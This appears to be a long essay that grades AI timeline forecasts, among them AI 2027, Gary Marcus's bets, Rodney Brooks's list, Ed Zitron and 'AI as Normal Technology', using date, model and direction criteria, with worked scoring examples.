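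Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasting team in August, had warned about some gaps in the model beforehand. He wrote that the team wasn't using research taste to predict when coding would be automated, although early results suggested that an Anthropic model already matched human experts on some tests of it. He added that the team hadn't updated its data on computing power since December, and that there were rumours of unusually large gains to come from the first stage of training. His warnings make the failure easier to forgive, as Cotra's warning about algorithms did in Bio Anchors. But he also listed problems that would have made AI later, so readers couldn't tell from his warnings which way the model was wrong.

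The repaired model gives a median date of February 2027 for the **superhuman AI researcher**, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Adding the authors' estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May makes the date later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but most of them start from METR's assessment of Anthropic or from figures that Anthropic's staff supplied, so they are not fully independent.

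Taking everything together, all the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo wrote that he felt afraid, sad and angry.

Mowshowitz (2026) took METR's report seriously but didn't go that far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought that anyone who listened to what AI companies were saying should have updated months earlier. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. If the authors mean 60% and Mowshowitz means 45%, their forecast will score only 0.4 bits better than his if the milestone arrives in 2027.

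### Direction against different baselines

*AI 2027* looks best when compared with what most people expected. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. The scenario puts this at the end of 2027, so its date will be closer than the survey median if this happens before about 2037. Todd's finding that almost everyone underestimated AI progress between early 2025 and late 2026 also counts in the scenario's favour.

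A sceptic who predicted in April 2025 only that progress would be slower than in the AI 2027 scenario would have been right at both the February and August gradings, by the authors' own figures. The November estimate reversed this, but only for the speed-up from AI at one company.

The baseline has moved too. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how many experts moved to later dates during 2025 and then reversed course within months. The *AI 2027* team did the same. Lifland went from 2030 to early 2032 and then to expecting a harder milestone in 2027. A reader who ignored every update and kept believing the April 2025 scenario would have been closer to the authors' November 2026 view than the authors were in January. That would have been luck, though, because the evidence in January favoured later dates.

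### Verdicts at four moments

| | Date | Model | Direction, against most forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Open, though Kokotajlo expected a miss | Little evidence either way | Unclear, as experts were moving to later dates |
| February 2026 | Open; progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | Computing mostly right, uplift far too high | Right on revenue, too fast on SWE-bench Verified |
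| August 2026 | Open; progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace | Right on automated coding, wrong on China and security | Right on most measures |
| November 2026 | Open; a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, according to the authors | Early speed-up supported, while the newer model failed | Right, and possibly too cautious about the speed-up |

The date column is still marked "open" in December 2026 because the scenario's most important deadlines all fall in the next thirteen months. Nobody knows whether Anthropic's acceleration will continue, or whether other companies have sped up in the same way. The step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence is also untested. If companies or governments slow development in 2027, the authors' November forecast will be void, and people will argue about whether the April 2025 scenario is void too, since one of its endings includes a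 slowdown.

The outcome will also be hard to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is hard to apply because it depends on which of two research teams a company would prefer, and no company will dismiss all its researchers to test that preference.

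Even a threshold that a company wrote for itself has been difficult to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was much help. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra read the policy and METR's public report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it only "plausible" that the mid-July models had passed an earlier warning threshold, although METR had seen the private data.

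## Forecasts of slow progress graded by the same criteria

*AI 2027* will be easy to grade a year from now because it predicts events month by month. Many of the people who found the scenario absurd said that AGI wasn't coming soon, or that it would never come from today's methods, but they gave no date, so their forecasts will be harder to grade.

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng as saying that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can is "still decades away or longer". If it arrives in 2030, he will have been wrong, but a grader couldn't call him right until about 2045. A forecast that says "soon" is even harder to grade. Marcus (2024) wrote in July of that year that generative AI "will soon flame out", though he didn't expect it to disappear completely. Two years later OpenAI and Anthropic had $100 billion in annualised revenue, which suggests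 that it hadn't flamed out, but "soon" doesn't set a date for grading the forecast.

Claims about methods have a different problem, which is that people can disagree about what counts as the method. Suppose a sceptic says that language models alone will never do reliable arithmetic, and then one does it by using a calculator. The two sides will disagree about whether the model or the calculator did the arithmetic, and they can't settle this unless the sceptic said beforehand what "alone" meant.

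Early grading puts sceptics at a disadvantage even when they give dates. As with Cotra's ten tasks, a forecast that AI will do something by a deadline can come true early, but until the deadline passes, a forecast that it won't can only be proved wrong.

Hit rates can also make a sceptic's forecasts look better than they were. Suppose AGI arrives in 2030, and a sceptic has predicted each January from 2020 to 2030 that it won't arrive that year. He was right ten times out of eleven. If he was 99% sure each time, his log penalties add up to 6.8 bits, nearly all from the 2030 forecast. Someone who made the same predictions with 90% confidence has the same hit rate but a total penalty of only 4.8 bits.

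### Rodney Brooks gives dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, shows that sceptics can make specific forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he posted a list of predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He has graded the list every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050. Most of the predictions have a "no earlier than" year, a "by" year or both. He labels the rest "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

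One of Brooks's predictions was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened one to the general public in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has stressed that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck, but his prediction didn't exclude services that use such help, so he was at least seven years too pessimistic.

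Brooks still did better than the obvious baseline, the car companies' own forecasts. In 2018 several of them were promising driverless taxis within a year or two, and he said they were underestimating how long it takes to get a new machine working on real streets. A city that planned its parking around the companies' dates would have done worse than one that listened to him. Readers can reach both verdicts on his forecast only because he gave a year.

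### Gary Marcus's bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, is probably the best-known critic of today's AI. He has offered to bet money on dated forecasts, though people often accuse him of vagueness.

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet that it wouldn't. The bet had five tests, including following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI would have to pass three of the five. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake and other experts joined in, which brought the pool to $500,000, according to Marcus and Wadhwa (2022). Musk didn't respond, which Marcus can't count as a win, but the offer committed Marcus to a forecast that anyone can grade in 2029.

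Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's offer of a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed on ten tasks, some as hard as writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, Marcus could expect to come out ahead if he thought his chance of winning was better than 9%, so the bet alone is weak evidence of his confidence.

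He also made the stronger forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the same ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved. Taylor graded the forecast correct. AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task by then, but not four of the ten.

Marcus did worse at forecasting progress in mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said AI-based "world-class mathematicians" would probably emerge within a year. Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy".

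Schmidt's one-year deadline fell sometime in 2026. In March, Howlett (2026) was still reporting, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, on an effort to find out whether language models could contribute meaningfully to research in pure maths. By September, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the deadline fell in the spring, Schmidt's forecast was several months too early.

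Marcus's defenders can also dispute what "world-class" means. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is starting to automate proof, but he sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. If being a world-class mathematician requires those abilities, Schmidt's forecast still hasn't come true.

But "pure fantasy" is a much stronger claim than "a bit early" or "only half of the job". If Marcus meant a 1% chance, his penalty is 6.6 bits on any reading that counts Schmidt's forecast as correct. Schmidt was also closer to what happened. A mathematics department that trusted Schmidt would have prepared months too early, while one that trusted Marcus would not have prepared at all.

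### Did scaling hit a wall?

Marcus's main claim is about what causes progress. In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that training larger neural networks on more data wouldn't produce reliable reasoning. He wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator does. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) said that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, after investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea.

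Later arguments about this claim followed the pattern of an early one between Marcus and Scott Alexander. Marcus had published lists of mistakes that OpenAI's GPT models made. Alexander pointed out that later models had fixed most of them, and expected the same to happen with image generators. Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Each list was a forecast of sorts, and most went out of date quickly, but it is much harder to check whether the underlying problem remains.

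The AI systems of 2026 make the claim even harder to grade. They are large neural networks, but companies also train them with reinforcement learning and connect them to search engines, programming tools and proof checkers. One commenter on frontpage, a site for programming news, argued that these systems are the kind of hybrid Marcus had asked for, in which a neural network proposes ideas and ordinary software checks them. Another replied that reinforcement learning is still deep learning, and that Marcus should admit he was wrong about the wall.

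In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave two reasons why it didn't mean AGI had arrived. First, Alpöge had guided the work for months. Second, he and Claude had relied on Lean, a symbolic program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but didn't lead to much outside chess.

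He also said he had predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction has held up well, and it is more useful than "deep learning is hitting a wall" because it indicates where AI should improve quickly and where progress should be slower.

His claim about human guidance is weaker. It may be true of the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI's AI solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours, so AI doesn't always need months of help from a brilliant mathematician to solve a famous problem.

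The wall argument contains several claims that deserve different grades:

- *Bigger models trained on more text won't be enough for AGI.* Nothing has refuted this. AI companies did add reinforcement learning and tools, and in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”* Marcus discusses why he thinks the field is quietly abandoning the idea of "just scale it".
- *Progress will therefore stall.* This was wrong, as the rise in FrontierMath scores shows.
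- *AI needs symbolic parts to reason reliably.* This is partly supported, but Lean only checks a proof. The neural network still has to find it.

Researchers could test the last claim by giving the same model the same problems with and without Lean. Marcus has a strong case if the model solves hardly any without Lean, but if it solves almost as many, the symbolic part contributes little to the reasoning.

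AI companies haven't published enough to settle this. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't said how often its system failed, or whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it after Lean found mistakes. He accepted that the system might be a real step towards AGI or just a clever use of Lean. His complaint and his uncertainty are both fair, and rather different from his usual headlines.

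Both sides can also define their terms so broadly that almost any successful AI system fits their account. Marcus can do this by counting every tool as symbolic, and his opponents by counting every use of extra computing power as scaling.

### The dataset of 2,218 claims

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is a programmer's attempt to grade Marcus's whole Substack newsletter. The programmer used language models to extract 2,218 claims from 474 posts published since May 2022 and score each one on the evidence available on 2 March 2026. The main scoring used Claude, and a separate check used ChatGPT to group the claims into 164 themes and compare them with AI companies' own documentation.

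Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked. He did best on specific technical faults, such as security weaknesses. In the frontpage discussion, davegoldblatt said that Claude had marked 57% of the 120 claims about hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) as supported, and 41% of the 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. The evidence most strongly contradicted his claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and Marcus made more of them as the contradictions accumulated.

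Nobody checked the verdicts by hand, and Claude's file doesn't record its reasons or sources. One commenter asked why Claude had marked as supported a claim that Tesla's product names might have caused deaths. In reply, the dataset's creator called the result "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict". He said that evidence existed, such as investigations by the US road safety regulator, but agreed that the dataset didn't show it.

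Many of the supported claims are also too easy. Another reader found "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand" among them, presumably about an AI-generated picture. It's true, but it deserves about as much credit as Kurzweil's prediction that the underclass would still be an issue in 2019.

Repetition makes the overall percentage even less useful. If Marcus says a hundred times that language models make things up, one correct belief counts as a hundred correct claims. One commenter suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. This would help with the habit that annoys his critics most, which is pointing out a real fault and concluding that the whole industry is about to collapse.

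The creator invited readers to spot-check the verdicts. A better check would be to draw 200 claims at random, remove the trivial ones and have several people grade the rest without seeing Claude's answers. That would show how often Claude's verdicts can be trusted, to within about seven percentage points if few claims drop out. Until someone does this, the dataset is useful for finding out what Marcus said and when, but it shouldn't be used to score him.

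The bubble claims show why the date of grading matters. The crash hadn't come by March 2026. On 5 November, Marcus announced that the bubble "may finally have popped". That day the Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). This is a serious fall, but not the end of the industry. A grader in 2027 may mark more of the same claims as right, but Marcus shouldn't get full credit for a crash if he had been predicting it for years without giving a date.

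### Ed Zitron's outcomes and his reasons

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, makes similar claims about AI companies. The programmer Dan Luu, who had earlier graded Kurzweil harshly, reviewed Zitron's record in 2026 in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu grades outcomes and reasoning separately. He points out that someone could reason sensibly and still get every prediction wrong, or get every prediction right for the wrong reasons.

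Luu thinks Zitron fails on both. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and was up 30% in the first half of 2026. In 2025, Google's revenue grew by 15% and Microsoft's by 17%.

Zitron's reasons were no better. His evidence about Meta was an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed more people using its products. He also blamed a Google executive for making search worse to raise revenue. Even if true, that would explain why Google was making more money in 2024, so it can't also show that Google was desperate.

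Zitron's claims also contradict each other. He said Google was putting AI everywhere out of desperation. If that were true, Google could have reached almost any number of users, yet he called its target of 500 million for its Gemini chatbot so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million. A grader using the model criterion could have spotted the contradiction before either forecast came due.

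Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, and Luu's method has weaknesses. He started from a list of predictions that ChatGPT found, and he says that his post almost certainly contains errors. But he corrects some unfair criticism of Zitron. A Reddit user had marked Zitron wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise the money, but Luu left the prediction out of the score because a company that loses money nearly always has to do one or the other.

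After several of his predictions missed, Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found that he made fewer dated claims from then on. Greenblatt worried about the same effect with Amodei. A scorecard can at least record this change.

Some of Zitron's supporters say he isn't wrong, just early. This off-on-timing defence might work for his forecasts of a financial crash, but not for his 2024 claim that models had stopped improving, because they have improved since and no later event can change that. Luu adds that even if OpenAI and Anthropic became worthless, people would still have the models' existing capabilities. A crash would therefore support Zitron's forecasts about finance but not his claims about the technology.

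### Dwarkesh Patel changes his date but keeps his bottleneck

A sceptic can also explain what is holding AI back and say when he expects that to change, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did in June 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his show, and found that they did a middling job and never got better at it. Patel (2025) argued that this inability to learn on the job was the main reason large companies weren't using AI to transform their work.

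He compared the way users have to teach a language model, by rewriting its instructions, to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one try. When a student makes a mistake, you send her away and write notes for the next student, who has to play from them. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for AI that could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, and on 2032 for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He also thought that if AI progress stopped the day he made these forecasts, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

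Two replies questioned the second date. Kokotajlo expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, because it would first automate AI research and then solve the remaining problems much faster than people could. Greenblatt thought the gap between how people and AI learn was a matter of degree. People learn by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, and reinforcement learning does something similar, but AI needs many more examples and is worse at judging its own work.

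Patel (2025) was still "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if a humanlike learner were close, companies would have little reason to train models in one skill after another.

Patel (2026) changed his forecast in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. AI's progress in mathematics and evidence of faster research inside Anthropic and OpenAI persuaded him. He thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics that AI does best, because researchers can measure whether a new training method works without a deep theory of why.

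Patel still thinks the bottleneck exists. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he now thinks that automated AI researchers will remove the bottleneck. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument to him seventeen months earlier.

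Patel's diagnosis still looks good, but his estimate of how long the problem would last may not hold up. The two dates he gave in 2025 should be graded separately, and neither can be graded yet. If AI learns on the job before 2030, Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 will have been closer than Patel's forecast of 2032.

Patel's view may also have changed too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence only about AI research. People who expect slower progress usually think the difficulty comes afterwards, when AI has to gather data about other kinds of work, so faster research at Anthropic doesn't show that they're wrong.

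The researcher Ege Erdil still has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a conversation in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. With Kokotajlo's figure treated as exactly 50%, a logarithmic score will put him 1.3 bits ahead if this happens and Erdil 0.7 bits ahead if it doesn't. Erdil also made predictions for 2027, including AI that can beat any game on the Steam store, which graders can check well before 2040.

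### AI as normal technology

The most careful sceptical forecast is much more about how quickly AI will be adopted than about its abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy roughly as electricity did. After a technology is invented, companies have to build products around it, and people have to reorganise their work before the products make much difference. Taylor quotes their conclusion that large economic and social effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

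In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes two reasons why the outside world might slow AI down. Developers of an AI that drives cars or books travel have to learn from its failures in real conditions, and those failures take time to collect. People may also refuse to be test subjects.

Fast gains in AI's abilities can't refute this forecast by themselves. Even if AI settled every open conjecture in mathematics next year, a hospital would still have to test a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The relevant evidence is how much people use AI and what happens to jobs and economic growth.

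Adoption of AI has been faster than expected but is still limited. AI was helping with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, according to Todd. Experts on the LEAP panel expected it to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. If the two measures are roughly comparable, that implies growth of about 26% a year, and AI would be helping with half of all work around 2035. If the share doubled every year instead, it would pass half in early 2029. Growth of 26% a year fits "decades" fairly well, especially since helping with a task is a long way from transforming it, but yearly doubling would not.

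As of October 2026, Todd found no large effects of AI on employment or GDP. One person on Taylor's list had predicted in 2025 that the AI agent Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months, and nothing like that happened.

**Growth** is harder to interpret, because building AI adds to GDP whether or not anyone benefits from using it. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the economist Torsten Slok that data centre investment contributed as much to American growth in the first half of 2025 as consumer spending did. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about the gains from using AI. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about a thousandth of the world's output, and software companies that adopted AI tools have produced less extra software than the gains in coding would suggest.

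The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor only slightly, because most forecasters also expected small economic effects by now. Small effects would begin to favor their forecast over most others only if they lasted into the 2030s. The forecast could fail sooner if an AI learned new jobs by itself, because that would remove some of the delays they describe.

Forecasts of slow progress would be easier to grade if forecasters stated what would count as failure. Guive Assadi, another forecaster on Taylor's list, gave less than a 30% chance that American unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. With a number like that, graders could check the "normal technology" view by 2030 instead of waiting until the 2040s.

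### Verdicts on the sceptics

These are the grades as of December 2026. The last column marks the forecasts that were right on one criterion and wrong on another.

| Forecast | Date | Model | Direction | Split verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Wrong | Right that deployment would be slow, but overestimated the delay | Right against car companies in 2018 | Yes |
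| Marcus: no system does more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Right | Little evidence | Right against Musk, who expected AI smarter than any human by then | No |
| Marcus: AI mathematicians within a year are "pure fantasy" | Right only on a strict reading | Right that checkable fields would gain most | Wrong against Schmidt | Yes |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | No date | Right that companies would add to scaling, wrong that progress would stall | Wrong against those who expected fast gains | Yes |
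| Zitron: models have stopped improving and big technology companies are dying | Wrong where he gave dates | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Patel in 2025: AI learns on the job in 2032 | Open | Bottleneck still there, though AI research may remove it sooner | Open against Kokotajlo's 2028 | Not yet |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: large effects take decades | Open | Supported so far | Right against predictions of mass job losses by now, level with most forecasters | Not yet |

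## Whether a model's early successes support its later predictions

*AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" disagree about almost everything after 2027, yet each has evidence in its favour. AI seems to be speeding up AI research, as *AI 2027* predicted, and the economy has barely changed, as "AI as Normal Technology" predicted. People who favour the model criterion tend to treat an early success like this as a reason to believe the rest of the forecast. Their critics reply that early data usually fit several models, including some that make very different predictions about later years.

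Bayes' theorem shows that each side is partly right. Suppose a reader considers three models equally likely. One predicts steady AI progress and then an explosion, one predicts steady progress throughout, and one predicts a stall. Two years of steady progress follow, which had a 60% chance under each of the first two models and a 10% chance under the third. The reader should now give the models probabilities of 46%, 46% and 8%. The explosion model has risen from 33% to 46%, but only because the stall model has become less likely, and it is still no more likely than the model of steady progress throughout.

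### Two curves through the same points

Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today, and researchers measure its time horizon for the next two years. One forecaster thinks the horizon will double every six months. Another thinks the first doubling will take seven months and each later one will take 10% less time than the one before.

| Month | Steady doubling | Doublings that get faster |
|---|---|---|
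| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 4 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 24 (end of the data) | 16 hours | 15.8 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 116 hours |
| 48 | 256 hours | about 2,000 hours |
| 60 | 1,024 hours | about 363,000 hours |

During the two years of data, the curves never differ by more than about 14%, which is too little for real measurements of time horizons to detect. One forecaster expects that by month 60 AI will do six months of human work at a time. The other expects about 180 years by then, and that forecaster's curve reaches infinity ten months later.

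Real data can also support both readings. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) plots the revenue of the leading AI companies on a logarithmic chart, where it looks like a straight line, meaning steady exponential growth. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. If both companies kept those rates, total growth would level off near tenfold a year, while someone who extrapolated the acceleration would expect far faster growth.

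One remedy is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest and see which predicts the hidden part best. Epoch AI did this for four measures of AI capability. Three of them, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023. Two separate straight trends, the second steeper than the first, predicted best, and the change seems to have come from reasoning models. This favours a single jump to a faster pace over doubling times that keep getting shorter, but it doesn't rule out another jump.

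### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*'s dates. He examined the code that estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive and did not critique the story itself.

The simpler of the model's two methods projected the time horizon forward until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to an exponential curve and 40% to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With their central numbers, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next 3.65 and so on. The total never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are included, so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years.

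The starting point makes little difference to that date. A Reddit user reran the simulation with AI that could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in 2025, instead of 15-minute ones, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median was 2035. The superexponential curve also reduces the effect of disagreements between the forecasters. One thought a superhuman coder needed a time horizon of six weeks, and Eli Lifland thought it needed ten years. Those thresholds are about 28 months apart on the exponential curve and less than eight months apart on the superexponential one. If a curve gives nearly the same date whatever AI can do today, measurements of current abilities are weak evidence for that date.

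titotal then fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted very well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a few months. The full model had at least nine adjustable numbers. He finished with six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to ignore, that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

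He also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research was going about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the model's own forecasters had guessed that AI tools had sped it up by between 3% and 30%. This is a more serious objection than the one about curve-fitting, because the model's result conflicts with its makers' own view of the past. A poor fit to past data can rule out a model, even though a good fit may not show which model is right.

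### The authors' reply

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes he had found. They agreed that the graph they had been sharing didn't represent their model, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. They also accepted that they had explained some things badly. For example, their "exponential" case also speeds up once the model adds AI's help with research. The write-up of their preferred method described a curve fitted to a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had adjusted by judgement.

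The forecasters kept their conclusion. They argued that nobody has data on future automation, so a modeller has to estimate its effects or leave out something important. They still found the faster curve plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Even without that curve, their updated model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They called the model the "least bad" one available and challenged others to build a better one.

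They first said titotal's critique wouldn't move their median much, then revised this to say it might. Their rebuilt model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), did give later dates. In August 2026, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One was that people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve, which could lead to "vastly different predictions", and this had been most of titotal's critique. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which also needs an assumption about the curve's shape.

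Being "least bad" is a reason to publish a model, and perhaps to use it, but the best available model can still deserve little confidence. One commenter on the reply distinguished evidence from a simple extrapolation of a trend from evidence based on the intuition of smart people with a good record, plus a model that they adjusted until it looked right. The commenter gave some weight to the second kind but felt that the forecast had been presented as the first.

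titotal's main worry was that people were basing life decisions on a shoddy model. A respondent who accepted his technical points thought he had drawn the wrong lesson, since someone who carries on as normal is also betting on a forecast, namely that AI won't change much. Saving less for a few years, or moving into AI safety work, may be a sensible hedge even if the dates are doubtful. The respondent also doubted that government policy could be robust to every date, because the best plan for the next five years is often a poor one for the next fifty.

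This is right about decisions, since a 25% chance can be enough to act on when acting late does the most harm. But if a number like 25% comes mostly from the forecasters' judgement, the evidence for it is their record.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's record rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described the next five years of AI one year at a time. Kokotajlo expected chatbots to become popular, companies to spend far more on training, and the US to restrict exports of AI chips to China.

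Scott Alexander graded the post very generously in *Introducing AI 2027*, listing only a few errors. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as predicted, AI became good at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025, and the expected flood of AI propaganda never arrived. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent grader, but other readers have also called the post prescient while finding many of its dates and details slightly off. The post has several misses when judged by its dates, some because events came early, but it did extremely well on direction compared with what most people expected in 2021.

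How much Kokotajlo's early success should raise trust in his later forecasts depends partly on how many of the people who write such scenarios are really good forecasters. Suppose a really good forecaster has a 50% chance of writing something as accurate as his post and an ordinary one has a 5% chance. If one in ten of the writers is really good, the success raises the chance that Kokotajlo is one of them from 10% to 53%. If only one in fifty is, the chance rises from 2% to 17%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the results shows why it matters how many forgotten scenarios there were. The dozens of predictions in the post also don't count as dozens of separate successes, since many of them follow from one belief, that larger language models would keep getting more useful.

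The post also stopped before the difficult part, when AI takes over AI research. In its version of 2026, people are getting used to AI assistants. Its success is good evidence that Kokotajlo could foresee what more computing power would do, but the later chapters of *AI 2027* depend on how fast AI improves itself. His record on that is short and mixed, since the scenario may have predicted the early speed-up better than his newer model did.

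### Near-term accuracy and long-term beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked the same people to forecast both the next few years and the rest of the century. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Once 38 of the short-term questions had answers, the institute checked whether the more accurate forecasters were more or less worried about AI. It found no clear relationship.

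The near-term results didn't settle the argument about risk, although many people had hoped they would. This is partly because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Even the AI questions may not have separated the two sides very well. Suppose the worried forecasters give some benchmark result a 30% chance and the unworried ones give it 25%. If it happens, a reader who thought both groups equally likely to be right should now favor the worried group by only 55% to 45%. It would take many independent questions like this to clearly favor one group.

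The survey about 2025 didn't separate people who expect human-level AI early from people who expect it late either. Short-term accuracy can still be informative. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, which is a reason to discount their dates for advanced AI. It is a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction, which also depend on whether people can control advanced AI and how governments would react.

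### A scenario at 70% of its speed

The pace multiplier seems to avoid these problems because it uses early results only to correct the dates. At 70% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the takeoff would run from about October 2027 to March 2029, if events are following the same path.

Suppose a scenario has each generation of AI building the next. The first takes six months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, so the sequence ends in an explosion after 30 months. In reality, the first also takes six months, but each later one takes 20% more time because the easy improvements run out. After three generations, 14.6 months have passed in the scenario and 21.8 in reality. A grader would report a multiplier of 67% and expect the explosion after 45 months, but it never happens because each generation takes longer than the last.

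In this example the multiplier falls from 82% after two generations to 67% after three and 45% after five, so a steady decline would give some warning to anyone who is stretching a calendar. *AI 2027*'s multiplier rose during 2026, which is mildly encouraging for its authors, though they had also changed the list of predictions.

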